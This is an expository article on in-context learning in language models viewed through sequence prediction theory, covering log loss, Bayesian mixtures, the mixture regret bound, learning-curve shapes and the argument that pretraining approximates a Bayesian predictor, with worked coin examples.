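# Explaining in-context learning in language models through sequence prediction theory

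## What in-context learning is and what needs explaining

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text (common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks) from a fixed list. The models trained at OpenAI for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had a list of 50,257 tokens. The model uses the tokens so far, called the context, to compute the probability that each token on the list comes next. To produce text, software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again.

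The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers in a neural network. Developers set the weights in a stage called pretraining. They run the model over a very large collection of text, compare its probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and use an optimisation algorithm to adjust the weights so that those tokens get more probability. The algorithm does this by lowering a quantity called log loss, explained below. Developers usually add further rounds of training, but once a model is in use its weights ordinarily stay fixed, so what a user types changes only the context.

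A language model's predictions improve as the context grows, even though its weights stay fixed. This improvement is called in-context learning. For example, halfway through an unfamiliar novel, a model gives the characters' names and the author's favorite phrases much more probability than it did on the first page.

### Two senses of the term

Many researchers use the phrase more narrowly to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains worked examples of a task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) brought this wide attention by testing it on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. For example, a prompt might pair "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then give "goodbye" on its own, and a capable model will put most of its probability on "au revoir". Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into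 a context of 2,048 tokens. The usual alternative, fine-tuning, retrains the weights for one task and took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. On one simple test, removing random symbols from a word, GPT-3 did better with more examples in the prompt, and the gain was steeper in larger models.

A few months earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had measured a more general effect in ordinary web text, with no task or labelled examples. They cut the text into contexts of 1,024 tokens and averaged the loss separately for each position. Loss fell roughly as a power law in position, so each doubling of the position cut it by about the same factor.

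In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) compared the two ideas and chose the general one. They measured it with a single score, the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, reasoning that the first 50 tokens are enough to establish a text's language and document type. They concede that the score does not isolate any particular ability. Loss could fall between those positions because a name keeps recurring or because the pattern of a list has become clear. Researchers still measure in-context learning this way. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tracks loss by position in models of 360 million to 3 billion weights, over contexts of up to 4,096 tokens.

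Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) give the broadest definition in *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*. They count any kind of sequence in which context "non-trivially" lowers the loss, meaning that the best predictor with access to all earlier observations beats the best predictor that has only the current observation and the time step. (If every sequence were identical, the time step would be enough to predict it, and there would be nothing to learn from context.) Their minimal case is a memory task, in which an item appears at the first step and the model has to reproduce it after a delay. A network trained on this task can reproduce items that never occurred in its training. They treat few-shot learning as a narrow part of in-context learning, in which the useful structure in the context consists of parallel pairs. Following an instruction, continuing a time series and working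 out what "it" refers to in a sentence also count.

Sequence prediction theory addresses the broad sense of in-context learning. Its theorems bound a predictor's total log loss over a whole sequence, whatever the sequence is about, without reference to tasks or labels. A few-shot prompt is also a sequence, so the theorems cover it, but they bear only indirectly on the accuracy of final answers, which researchers usually report for few-shot learning.

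### Log loss and code length

The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that occurred, measured in bits if the logarithm is base 2. For example, a predictor for a two-symbol alphabet might give A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2 at every step, the numbers used in a worked example in *Language Models as Zero-shot Lossless Gradient Compressors* (2024). Its loss is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, when A occurs and about 2.32 bits when B occurs. Its total loss on the sequence AABA is therefore 3.29 bits, compared with 4 bits for a predictor that always gives the two symbols equal probability. On BBBA it would lose 7.29 bits, so confident predictions reduce the loss only when they are right. If A occurs 80 per cent of the time, independently at each step, the average loss is 0.72 bits per symbol, and no predictor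 can achieve a lower average.

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so the total loss depends only on the probability that the predictor assigns to the whole sequence. For AABA, this probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.1024, and −log₂ 0.1024 is again 3.29.

The total is also approximately the length of the sequence when compressed by a method called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the predicted probabilities, so that A gets the part from 0 to 0.8 and B gets the rest. The first symbol of AABA selects A's part, which the encoder divides in the same proportions for the second symbol, and so on. After four symbols the interval runs from 0.512 to 0.6144. Its width is 0.1024, the probability of the sequence. The encoder then needs only enough binary digits to identify a point inside the interval, in this case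 five (10001). A decoder with the same predictor can repeat the divisions and recover the sequence. Likely sequences end in wide intervals, which take few digits to locate.

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) states that for a sequence of any length, the code exceeds the log loss by at most a constant number of bits, so lowering the loss and shortening the code are the same task. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) traces this idea to Claude Shannon's papers of 1948 and 1951. However, the decoder must already have the predictor, and a large language model takes up a lot of space. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) adds the size of the model's weights to the size of the compressed output, and by that measure scaling a model up beyond a certain point makes compression worse. In-context learning concerns only the bits needed to encode a new sequence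 once the weights are in place. A model that learns in context needs fewer bits for later tokens than for earlier ones.

### Sources, priors, posteriors and mixtures

A source is a probability distribution that generates sequences. The coin-like process that produces A 80 per cent of the time is one source, and its mirror image, which produces A 20 per cent of the time, is another. Suppose one of these two sources generates a sequence and the predictor has no information about which.

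A Bayesian mixture starts by giving each candidate source a weight, here one half each. These starting weights are the prior. After each symbol, the mixture uses Bayes' theorem to update them. It multiplies each source's weight by the probability that source gave the symbol, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This shifts weight towards the sources that gave the symbol more probability. The updated weights are the posterior. The mixture predicts the next symbol by averaging the candidates' predictions, weighted by the posterior. On AABA it behaves as follows.

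| Symbols so far | Posterior weight of the source that favours A | Mixture's probability for A | Next symbol | Log loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 | A | 1.00 |
| A | 0.80 | 0.68 | A | 0.56 |
| AA | 0.94 | 0.76 | B | 2.09 |
| AAB | 0.80 | 0.68 | A | 0.56 |

The mixture loses 4.20 bits in all, 0.91 more than a predictor that used the A-favouring source from the start. A theorem called the mixture bound limits this excess to one bit when the prior weight is one half. The sources, the prior and the updating rule are the same in every row, so the predictions change only because the context does. Averaged over all sequences, the mixture's loss is 1 bit on the first symbol and 0.90 on the second, and it keeps falling towards 0.72. By the broad definition, then, even a fixed formula with two candidate sources learns in context.

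In-context learning comes from uncertainty about the source of a sequence. In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on sequences from a single biased coin. The loss stayed flat from the first position to the last, because the coin's bias was already known and there was nothing more to learn from the context.

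Real text has no such tidy list of sources. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) describes a common idealisation in which each document has its own hidden context, which determines how likely each next word is. For example, the words likely to follow "reduce the" in a cookery blog differ from those in a court judgment. Under this idealisation, the text on the web comes from an enormous number of sources, and a reader starts each document without knowing which source produced it.

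### The puzzle and three answers to it

The fall in loss with position is not very surprising by itself. Olsson and colleagues remark that using earlier elements to predict later ones is in some sense just what a sequence model is for. Riechers and colleagues argue that in-context learning is a mathematically inevitable result of successful pretraining. The training loss on a sequence is the sum of the losses at each position, so a model that minimises it has to predict as well as possible at every position given what precedes it. For a stationary source (one whose statistics do not change over time), the best achievable loss never rises as the context gets longer. However, it can stay constant, as it does in their coin example. The argument also assumes that pretraining has succeeded, and it covers only sequences like those in the training data.

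The speed of in-context learning needs explaining. A model can pick up the pattern of a new sequence within a few dozen symbols, yet its pretraining requires vastly more text. DeepSeek (2026) pretrained the two models of its V4 series on 32 and 33 trillion tokens. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021).

Comparing trillions with dozens exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because pretraining has to supply vocabulary, grammar and facts on every subject at once, while the context perhaps only needs to select from what is already there. But this explanation only works if pretraining produces both a stock of possibilities and an efficient rule for choosing among them, and nobody programmed such a rule. The optimisation algorithm only raised the probability of the next token. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether GPT-3 learned new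 tasks from its prompts or recognised patterns from its training. Six years later, Li and Teng (2026) still write in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* that it is not fully understood how such a simple objective produces these abilities.

One answer is that pretraining builds a Bayesian mixture predictor. If the training text comes from many sources, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is the mixture of those sources, each with a prior weight equal to its share of the text. A network that gets close enough to this minimum must then give nearly the same predictions as the mixture. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021) proposed an early version in which the model infers a hidden concept that the examples in a prompt share. The network need not carry out Bayes' theorem explicitly. Researchers call its predictions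 "amortised" because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, pretraining learns the computationally demanding inference rule once and the model reuses it on every new context. On this view, pretraining uses its trillions of tokens to learn the sources and their weights. The model can then adapt to a new sequence with little extra loss, because even if the sequence comes from a source with a prior weight of one in a million, the mixture's total log loss exceeds that source's by at most about 20 bits.

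A bolder answer is that pretraining builds something close to Solomonoff induction, a mixture over every source that a computer program can generate, with larger prior weights for sources with shorter programs. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly, so a network could at best approximate it. If the claim is right, fast adaptation would extend to sequences unlike anything in the training data, provided that a fairly short program generates them. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review from Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, defends the mixture account and argues that it leads to Solomonoff's predictor in the limit, given rich enough data, expressive enough networks and strong enough optimisation. The review counts today's models among the most practical approximations to that predictor so far.

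Sceptics answer that the theory describes good prediction but does not explain the learning. The theorems hold for anything that predicts as the mixture does, however it came about, but they do not show that a given network predicts this way. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) warns that Bayesian behaviour "cannot be inferred from good average loss alone", and Li and Teng prove that a predictor very close to the mixture on average can still do badly on sources with small prior weights. Explaining the learning itself would require studying how training shapes the network and the mechanisms it ends up with, such as the induction heads described by Olsson and colleagues, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

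## What sequence prediction theory guarantees

The mixture bound limits how much more total log loss a Bayesian mixture can have than any source it contains. The limit is a fixed number of bits that depends only on the source's prior weight, and it holds for every sequence, however long. Researchers who use sequence prediction theory to explain in-context learning rely mainly on this result.

### The bound and its proof

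So far the mixture has appeared as a running average of forecasts, with weights that change after every symbol. The proof works with the probability of a whole sequence instead. Call the sources S₁, S₂ and so on, their prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and the sequence x. The mixture gives x the probability

M(x) = w₁S₁(x) + w₂S₂(x) + …

Averaging the sources' predictions by their posterior weights gives the same predictor as before. After x, the source Sᵢ has posterior weight wᵢSᵢ(x)/M(x) and predicts the next symbol a with probability Sᵢ(xa)/Sᵢ(x), where xa means x followed by a. The product of these two terms, summed over all the sources, is M(xa)/M(x), which is the probability of a given x under M.

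Now pick any source S in the mixture, with prior weight w. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a proof that comes down to three lines:

1. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one term: M(x) ≥ w·S(x).
2. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality: −log M(x) ≤ −log S(x) + log(1/w).
3. The left side is the mixture's total log loss on x, and −log S(x) is the source's. The mixture's regret against S is therefore at most log(1/w).

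The proof does not depend on the length of x or on the nature of the sources, which may have long memories or change their statistics halfway through. Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* makes no structural assumptions about them. The proof also doesn't require the predictor to use Bayes' theorem, since any predictor that satisfies line 1 also satisfies line 3.

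The inequality comes from an exact identity. The posterior weight of S after x is w·S(x)/M(x), so S(x)/M(x) equals the posterior weight divided by the prior weight. The logarithm of S(x)/M(x) is the regret, which gives

regret = log(posterior weight / prior weight).

Because a posterior weight cannot exceed one, the identity gives the same bound again. The mixture's regret approaches log(1/w) only as the posterior weight of S approaches one. If the evidence has lowered that weight below its starting value, the regret is negative, which means the mixture has predicted the sequence better than S has.

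### Three coins

Suppose three coins produce a 1 with probability 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, each has a prior weight of one third, and the sequence is 11011101. The sequence has six 1s and two 0s, so the 0.8 coin gives it a probability of 0.8⁶ × 0.2² = 0.0105, a loss of 6.58 bits. The mixture gives it the average of the three coins' probabilities, 0.0048, a loss of 7.70 bits.

| Coin | Loss on 11011101 (bits) | Posterior weight | Mixture's regret against it (bits) |
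|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 14.58 | 0.003 | −6.88 |
| 0.5 | 8.00 | 0.271 | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | 6.58 | 0.727 | 1.12 |

The bound is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for all three coins. The identity gives the last column. For the 0.8 coin, log₂(0.727 ÷ 0.333) is 1.12. The mixture's probability of a 1 on the next flip is 0.717, the average of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 weighted by the posterior.

Regret can fall as well as rise. After the first six symbols, the mixture's regret against the 0.8 coin was 1.27 bits. The next symbol, a 0, reduced it to 0.90 bits, because the 0.8 coin had given that 0 a probability of only 0.2, while the mixture, which still gave weight to other coins, had given it 0.26. If the 0.8 coin is the source, its posterior weight will approach one as more symbols arrive, and the regret will approach 1.58 bits.

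With equal prior weights, the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of sources, so doubling the number of sources adds one bit. No predictor can guarantee a smaller bound for every possible list of sources. Suppose each of N sources always produces the same sequence, and no two sources share a sequence. The probabilities that a predictor assigns to these sequences add up to at most one, so at least one sequence gets 1/N or less. On that sequence, the predictor's log loss is at least log N, while the source that produces it has zero loss. Hutter also proves that no predictor can do at least as well as the mixture on every source in the class and strictly better on one of them.

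### Sequences that no source generated

The proof holds even if none of the sources generated the sequence, so they could just as well be other forecasters. This is the setting of prediction with expert advice, a field in which researchers compare a forecaster with a panel of others, called "experts", without assuming anything about where the data come from.

Suppose three weather services each publish a daily probability of rain. A newspaper combines their forecasts into a Bayesian mixture, giving the services equal weights at first and then updating the weights by Bayes' theorem. The newspaper's total log loss will never exceed that of the best service by more than about 1.58 bits. This bound holds for any number of days, even if the weather follows none of the services' models and nobody knows until the end which service was best.

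Sterkenburg reads the mixture this way, as a method for pooling predictors. This reading suits language better than assuming a true source, because it is hard to believe that any document came from a single distribution on a list. The guarantee is only relative, so if every expert forecasts badly, the mixture may too. (It is a separate problem when the list leaves out the source that matters, and this comes up again with tasks that are new to a model.) Sterkenburg adds that low regret is weaker than convergence. Even when some expert's forecasts converge on a particular sequence, the mixture's may not.

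The constant bound is also specific to log loss. Suppose instead that a predictor must name one symbol at each step and is scored by its number of wrong guesses. Hutter bounds the expected number of extra mistakes it makes by using the mixture instead of the true source. This bound grows with the square root of the number of mistakes that a predictor using the true source would make. He finds that bounds for expert-advice methods have the same structure, although the algorithms and proofs differ. Few-shot accuracy counts right and wrong answers, so this looser guarantee is the one that applies to it.

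### The expected form

If one of the sources generated the sequence, the bound also limits how much the mixture's forecasts differ from that source's, on average. At each step, the mixture's expected extra loss over the true source is the KL divergence between their forecasts for the next symbol. Total log loss is a sum over steps, so the expected regret is the sum of these divergences, averaged over all the sequences the source could produce. This average is therefore at most log(1/w), however many steps there are. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, credit the result to Ray Solomonoff, who proved it in 1978.

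The total divergence stays finite over infinitely many symbols, so the average per symbol shrinks toward zero. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* points out that the average over the first n symbols is at most log(1/w)/n. For the three coins, this bound is less than 0.002 bits per symbol over a thousand symbols.

Hutter converts the bound into a count of bad forecasts. The squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones, summed over both symbols and all steps, have an expected total of at most ln 3, or about 1.10. If the forecast probability of a 1 is off by more than 0.1, the probability of a 0 is off by the same amount, so that step adds more than 0.02 to the total. The expected number of such forecasts is therefore below 55, even in an infinite sequence.

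### Three shapes of learning curve

Once we know the class of sources, we can use the bound to make a prediction about in-context learning. The excess loss at a position is the expected loss there minus the level the expected loss eventually settles at. How fast the excess loss falls depends on how much there is to learn about the source.

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby, in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, measure this with predictive information, the average number of bits that a sequence's past carries about its whole future. It equals the total excess loss so far, and its rate of growth is the learning curve. They found three patterns of growth and illustrated them with simulated chains of a billion magnetic spins. Each spin points up or down, so a chain is a long binary sequence. A number called the coupling sets how strongly one spin tends to line up with another.

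In one chain, every coupling linked neighbouring spins and had the same known value. Only the latest spin helped to predict the next one, so predictive information stayed constant as the observed stretch grew. In another, the coupling took a new random value every 400,000 spins. An observer could estimate the current value more precisely from a longer stretch, so predictive information grew logarithmically. The last chain also had random couplings between distant spins. Longer stretches let an observer detect ever weaker influences, and predictive information grew as a power of the stretch's length. Total entropy grew almost linearly and looked much the same in all three chains, and the differences in predictive information appeared only when Bialek and colleagues subtracted the linear part.

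| What is unknown | Total excess loss after n symbols | Excess loss on the next symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Which of N listed sources is at work | at most log₂ N bits | falls to zero, exponentially for a few distinct coins |
| The values of k real-valued parameters | about (k/2) log₂ n bits | about k/2n nats |
| Detail that keeps emerging as n grows | proportional to n^α, with α between 0 and 1 | proportional to n^(α−1) |

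(A nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural, and equals 1.44 bits. The first row assumes that each listed source has a steady loss of its own, as a coin does.)

The mixture bound doesn't apply directly to the middle row. If a coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, each exact value has a prior weight of zero, so the bound is log(1/0), which is infinite. We can get a finite bound by grouping nearly equal biases. A sequence of n flips can only locate a bias to within about 1/√n, so there are roughly √n distinguishable groups, each with about 1/√n of the prior weight. The bound for each group is log √n = ½ log n. Each of k parameters contributes this amount, for a total of (k/2) log n. Hutter gives the same intuition for the logarithmic growth. The formula omits a constant that depends on the prior and the source.

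The coin sequence 11011101 illustrates this. If all biases are equally likely at the start, then after h ones in n flips the mixture gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being a one, which here is 7/10. Its total loss on the eight symbols is 7.98 bits. The best single coin in hindsight has a bias of 0.75 and a loss of 6.49 bits, so the regret is 1.49 bits. The rule of thumb gives ½ log₂ 8 = 1.5 bits, though such a close match is partly luck for a sequence this short.

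The excess loss at position n is the slope of (k/2) ln n, which is k/(2n), so it halves each time the context doubles. Riechers and colleagues derived the same curve by starting with N coins whose biases are evenly spaced and letting N grow. With three coins, the excess eventually falls exponentially. The decline slows as N grows, and in the limit the excess is about 1/(2n) nats at position n.

The number of parameters can be a misleading guide to how much data learning requires. Bialek and colleagues describe a family of wave-shaped distributions with one parameter, the frequency of the wave. If very high frequencies are possible, some wrong frequency will put nearly all of the first few data points on its crests and fit them better than the right one. Learning then stalls until there are enough data to rule those frequencies out, after which the estimate quickly approaches the true frequency.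 The ½ log n formula eventually holds, but there is no general limit on how much data that takes.

In the last row of the table, the number of things to learn grows with the data. Bialek and colleagues work through the case of estimating a smooth probability density curve without assuming a formula for it. With n observations one can resolve about √n separate stretches of the curve, so the effective k grows as √n. The excess loss k/2n then falls only as 1/√n, and halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. They saw hints that language belongs in this class. They also suspected that in real problems the effective number of parameters may be so large that nobody ever has enough data for the logarithmic formula to apply.

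Both of these slower curves are power laws in the excess loss. The exponent is −1 for a fixed number of parameters and closer to zero when detail keeps emerging, so it matters more than the power-law shape of a plot of loss against position.

### Falling loss without a mixture

Part of the fall in loss has a simpler explanation. For a stationary source, the best achievable expected loss never rises as context grows, and Riechers and colleagues build their case on this fact. That loss is the conditional entropy of a symbol given its context. First, predicting the symbol at position n + 1 from all n symbols before it is at least as easy as predicting it from the last n − 1, since a forecaster can ignore the extra symbol. Second, because the statistics don't depend on position, predicting position n + 1 from the last n − 1 symbols is exactly as hard as predicting position n from the n − 1 symbols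 before it.

The argument needs no list of sources or prior weights, so falling loss is not evidence that a model is weighing candidate sources. Riechers and colleagues give examples where the loss falls even though the predictor knows the source completely. In one, a 1 can never follow a 1, so a single symbol shows whether the next one can vary. The loss drops after that symbol and then stays flat. In another, every run of 1s between two 0s has an even length, and the loss falls exponentially as the predictor works out its position in the run. For a source that produces matched brackets, the loss falls as a power law. Natural language has both nested grammar and large differences between documents, so Riechers and colleagues identify at least two separate origins for a power law there. Predictive information cannot separate the two because, as Bialek and colleagues show, it combines what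 a predictor gains by learning unknown parameters with what it gains from long-range correlations within a known source.

The conditional-entropy argument gives no rate either, and it concerns only an average over everything the source produces. When someone picks one of the three coins at random, the mixture's expected loss is 1 bit on the first symbol and 0.96 on the second, and it eventually falls to 0.81. If the coin is the fair one, the expected loss first rises, from 1 bit to 1.04 on the second symbol, because the first symbol moves the mixture's forecast from 0.5, which is exactly right for that coin, to 0.62 or 0.38. Riechers and colleagues found the same early rise with many coins. A model whose predictions get worse over the first few examples may therefore be behaving as an ideal predictor would.

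Ordinary documents are only roughly stationary. A web page that opens with a standard legal notice and continues with a list of serial numbers becomes harder for any predictor to predict as it goes on. For such a page, the mixture bound is the stronger of the two results because it compares the mixture's loss with a source's loss on the same serial numbers. Both losses may rise while the regret stays within log(1/w).

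### What the bound leaves open

The bound limits the total regret but not when it occurs. For example, two sources might both produce fair coin flips for a million symbols, after which one produces only 1s and the other only 0s. An equal-weight mixture of the two has no regret for the first million symbols, then one bit of regret on the next. The learning-curve formulas do describe when regret occurs, but only because they rely on much stronger assumptions about the class of sources.

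On a single sequence, the mixture can also do much worse than the expected form of the bound suggests. Lattimore and colleagues construct an example from a fair coin and a source that produces only 1s. Suppose the two have equal prior weights, and the coin is the true source but lands on 1 ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The mixture then puts nearly all its weight on the other source and gives a 0 a probability of 1 in 2,050. If a 0 comes next, the mixture's loss on that symbol is about 11 bits, 10 more than the coin's. Its total regret against the coin is still exactly one bit, as the bound requires, because it had gained about 9 bits on the coin during the run of 1s. But the KL divergences between the coin's forecasts and the mixture's, which have an expected total of at most one bit, add up to about 24 bits over these eleven steps.

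Lattimore and colleagues show that such runs are rare enough to control. When the prior weight is one half, a simple argument from the expected form shows that the divergences total more than 1,000 bits with probability at most one in a thousand. Their theorem lowers the limit to about 283 bits for the same probability. As the permitted chance of failure δ shrinks, their limit grows with the square of log(1/δ) instead of with 1/δ, and the coin example proves that this is close to the best possible.

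The theory also leaves the choice of prior open, and a bad prior makes the bound useless. For example, a mixture could give equal weight to 256 sources, each of which predicts a different binary sequence of length eight with certainty. The bound is then 8 bits. The mixture gives each symbol a probability of one half at every step, so it loses exactly 8 bits on every sequence. This satisfies the theorem, but the mixture learns nothing. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) make the same point about predicting functions in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Bayes' rule determines every inference once someone has chosen a prior, but the theory in effect leaves that choice to human designers.

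The theorem does not account for computation. Going from a million equally weighted sources to a billion raises the bound from about 20 bits to 30, but a program that updates every weight after every symbol has a thousand times as much work to do. Some mixtures require little computation despite their size. The mixture over all possible coin biases, for example, needs only counts of the 1s and 0s. But Sterkenburg explains that the mixture over all computable sources is not itself computable. Bialek and colleagues note that there may be no efficient algorithm for finding the model behind a sequence, and that the computation required may grow with the length of the observations, but they set the issue aside. For sources as varied as those behind human writing, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* describes the explicit Bayesian update as computationally demanding or intractable.

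## The view that pretraining produces a Bayesian mixture predictor

Several researchers at Google DeepMind argue that pretraining avoids the computation that an explicit Bayesian mixture requires, because a network trained with log loss learns to predict as the mixture does.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, set out the argument for a method called memory-based meta-learning. Meta-learning means training a system on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. In the memory-based kind, the network adapts to a new sequence through its memory of what it has read, and its weights stay fixed. Training repeats three steps:

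1. Pick a source at random, with fixed probabilities.
2. Generate a sequence from that source.
3. Adjust the network's weights to lower its log loss on the sequence.

The network receives the sequence but not the identity of the source that produced it. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues) extends the argument to language models, for which a huge collection of text replaces the first two steps.

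### Why log loss favours the mixture

One of the two earlier sources produces A 80 per cent of the time, and the other 20 per cent. If training picks each source half the time, about 500 of 1,000 training sequences will begin with A, 400 from the first source and 100 from the second. Another A follows in 320 of the 400 and in 20 of the 100. So A follows A in 340 of the 500 cases, or 68 per cent, which equals the mixture's forecast after one A.

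The sequences that begin with A contain the two sources in the ratio 80 to 20, which is the posterior, even though nobody has applied Bayes' theorem. Ortega and colleagues regard it as the key insight that the training data are already filtered by Bayes' rule, so a network only has to match the frequencies in the data. Doing so minimises expected log loss. On the second symbol, the forecast of 0.68 has an average loss of 0.90 bits, compared with 1 bit for a network that stays at 0.5 and 0.96 bits for one that jumps straight to 0.8. Training therefore penalises both slow and hasty learning.

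The general proof uses Gibbs' inequality. Let w₁, w₂ and so on be the probabilities with which training picks the sources. A sequence x then turns up in training with probability M(x), the weighted sum that defines the mixture. Any other predictor Q has an expected log loss equal to the sum of −M(x) log Q(x) over all sequences. Subtracting the mixture's own expected loss leaves

extra loss of Q = Σ M(x) log(M(x)/Q(x)),

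which is the KL divergence between M and Q. To show that it is never negative, start from the fact that ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = Q(x)/M(x) gives

Σ M(x) ln(Q(x)/M(x)) ≤ Σ M(x)(Q(x)/M(x) − 1) = Σ Q(x) − Σ M(x) ≤ 0.

The sums run over the sequences that training can produce, so M's probabilities add up to one and Q's to at most one. Reversing the sign gives the result. The extra loss is zero only if Q(x) = M(x) for every such sequence, so only the mixture has the lowest expected loss. Each source's prior weight in the mixture is the frequency with which training picks that source.

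Two predictors that assign the same probabilities to whole sequences also make the same next-symbol forecast at every step. A network that reaches the minimum pretraining loss therefore updates its forecasts as Bayes' theorem requires, even though its weights no longer change.

### What an optimal network inherits

Such a network also inherits the mixture bound on every sequence that training could produce.

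The training data also supply the network's prior. Ortega and colleagues use the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 as an example. Most people continue it with 5, but the formula t⁴ − 10t³ + 35t² − 49t + 24 fits all four numbers and gives 29 next. A person designing a mixture by hand would have to decide how much less weight to give the formula. A trained network learns the weighting from its data, in which counting is far more common than that polynomial.

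Ortega and colleagues also examined what a small network stores. A coin predictor needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads can leave it in the same state. A diagram of these states forms a triangular grid. When they trained a network with 20 memory cells on sequences of ten flips and plotted its memory states in two dimensions, they found nearly the same grid. But training with log loss does not force a network to store only the counts, and they report that networks trained from different random starting points can end up with different sets of states.

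Genewein and colleagues use the result to explain why in-context learning is fast. No predictor has a lower expected loss than the mixture on sequences drawn from the training distribution, so none adapts faster on average, and an optimal network must adapt just as fast. The argument leaves open what computation the network performs. Other researchers have found transformers that carry out something like gradient descent on the examples in a prompt. Genewein and colleagues see no conflict with their account, since gradient descent may be a good way to compute the mixture's prediction for that kind of task.

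Genewein and colleagues also explain prompting as an attempt to move the posterior towards a desired source. For example, one could show a coin predictor 70 heads and 30 tails to prepare it for a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. With a uniform prior over biases, its next forecast for heads is then 71/102, or about 0.70. They say that some prompt can always concentrate the posterior on a single source if that source has a positive prior weight, but no prompt can if the weight is zero. A prompt also usually cannot keep the posterior on two separate sources at once. No sequence of flips will concentrate the coin predictor's posterior around both 0.2 and 0.8, for example, because that posterior always has a single peak. Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the prior.

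### What the argument assumes

The proof concerns the best possible predictor. Applying it to a trained network requires assuming that the architecture can represent the mixture and that the optimisation algorithm finds weights that do. Ortega and colleagues assume both and do not address how good the approximation is. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) treats the quality of the approximation as an important open question, since networks might "operate primarily in a suboptimal regime" that Bayesian theory describes poorly.

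Limited data are also a problem, because the predictor with the lowest possible loss on a fixed set of training sequences is one that has memorised them, rather than the mixture that generated them. The argument therefore holds only if the network receives an unlimited supply of fresh sequences or generalises from the ones it has. Genewein and colleagues list limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation as the causes of the approximation gap.

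Finally, the training distribution has to cover the sequences on which people use the model. Gibbs' inequality doesn't constrain a network's predictions on sequences that never occur in training, and in practice it constrains them very little on rare ones. If one in a million training sequences is of a certain kind, a network can lose an extra 100 bits on each of these and raise its expected loss by only 0.0001 bits. Ortega and colleagues give the example of sequences longer than those in training, where a network's behaviour depends on how well it generalises.

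### Prompts that look unlike documents

A few-shot prompt is a rare sequence of this kind. Xie and colleagues describe a prompt that gives Albert Einstein's nationality on one line and Mahatma Gandhi's on the next, then begins a line about Marie Curie. Biographies often go from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model can learn from them how names and nationalities go together. But biographies hardly ever go from one person's nationality straight to another person's name, as the prompt does from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

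To study whether a mixture could cope with such jumps, Xie and colleagues assumed that a hidden Markov model generates each document. Such a model moves at random among unseen states and emits a token from each. The document's concept (biography, for example) sets the probabilities of moving between states, and the training distribution is a mixture over concepts. A prompt consists of short examples that share a concept but each start afresh, separated by a delimiter such as a line break. They also assumed that the language model matches the mixture exactly, so they only had to work out what the mixture would predict after a prompt.

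The mixture bound doesn't resolve this, because it only keeps the mixture's total loss close to that of the right concept, which also predicts the jumps badly. A wrong concept that assigns the jumps higher probability than the right one does could gain posterior weight.

Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept comes to dominate the prediction if each example provides more evidence for it than the joins between examples can cancel. For each wrong concept, they add up the KL divergences between the right concept's predictions and the wrong one's over the tokens of one example. This total is the average evidence an example provides for the right concept over the wrong one, and it must exceed an upper limit on the contrary evidence from the join and the fresh start. If an example supplies 3 bits of evidence and the join can cancel at most 2, the odds in favour of the right concept at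 least double with each example on average, and after 20 examples they have grown by a factor of about a million.

If the condition holds for every wrong concept, the model's top choice for the final answer becomes the best possible one as the number of examples grows without limit. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they add evidence without adding joins, so tokens in the questions help as well as those in the answers. If a wrong concept fails the condition, its forecasts must be close to the right concept's. Under some further assumptions, the excess error then falls roughly in inverse proportion to the length of the examples. The theorem gives no estimate of how many examples a model needs, and it applies only if the shared concept is in the training mixture.

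### The GINC experiment

Xie and colleagues tested these ideas on GINC, a synthetic dataset of 1,000 documents and about 10 million tokens generated from five concepts. They trained transformers and LSTMs (older networks that process one token at a time and carry a memory forward), then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of 3 to 10 tokens each. Both kinds of network were more accurate when the prompts had more examples and when the examples were longer.

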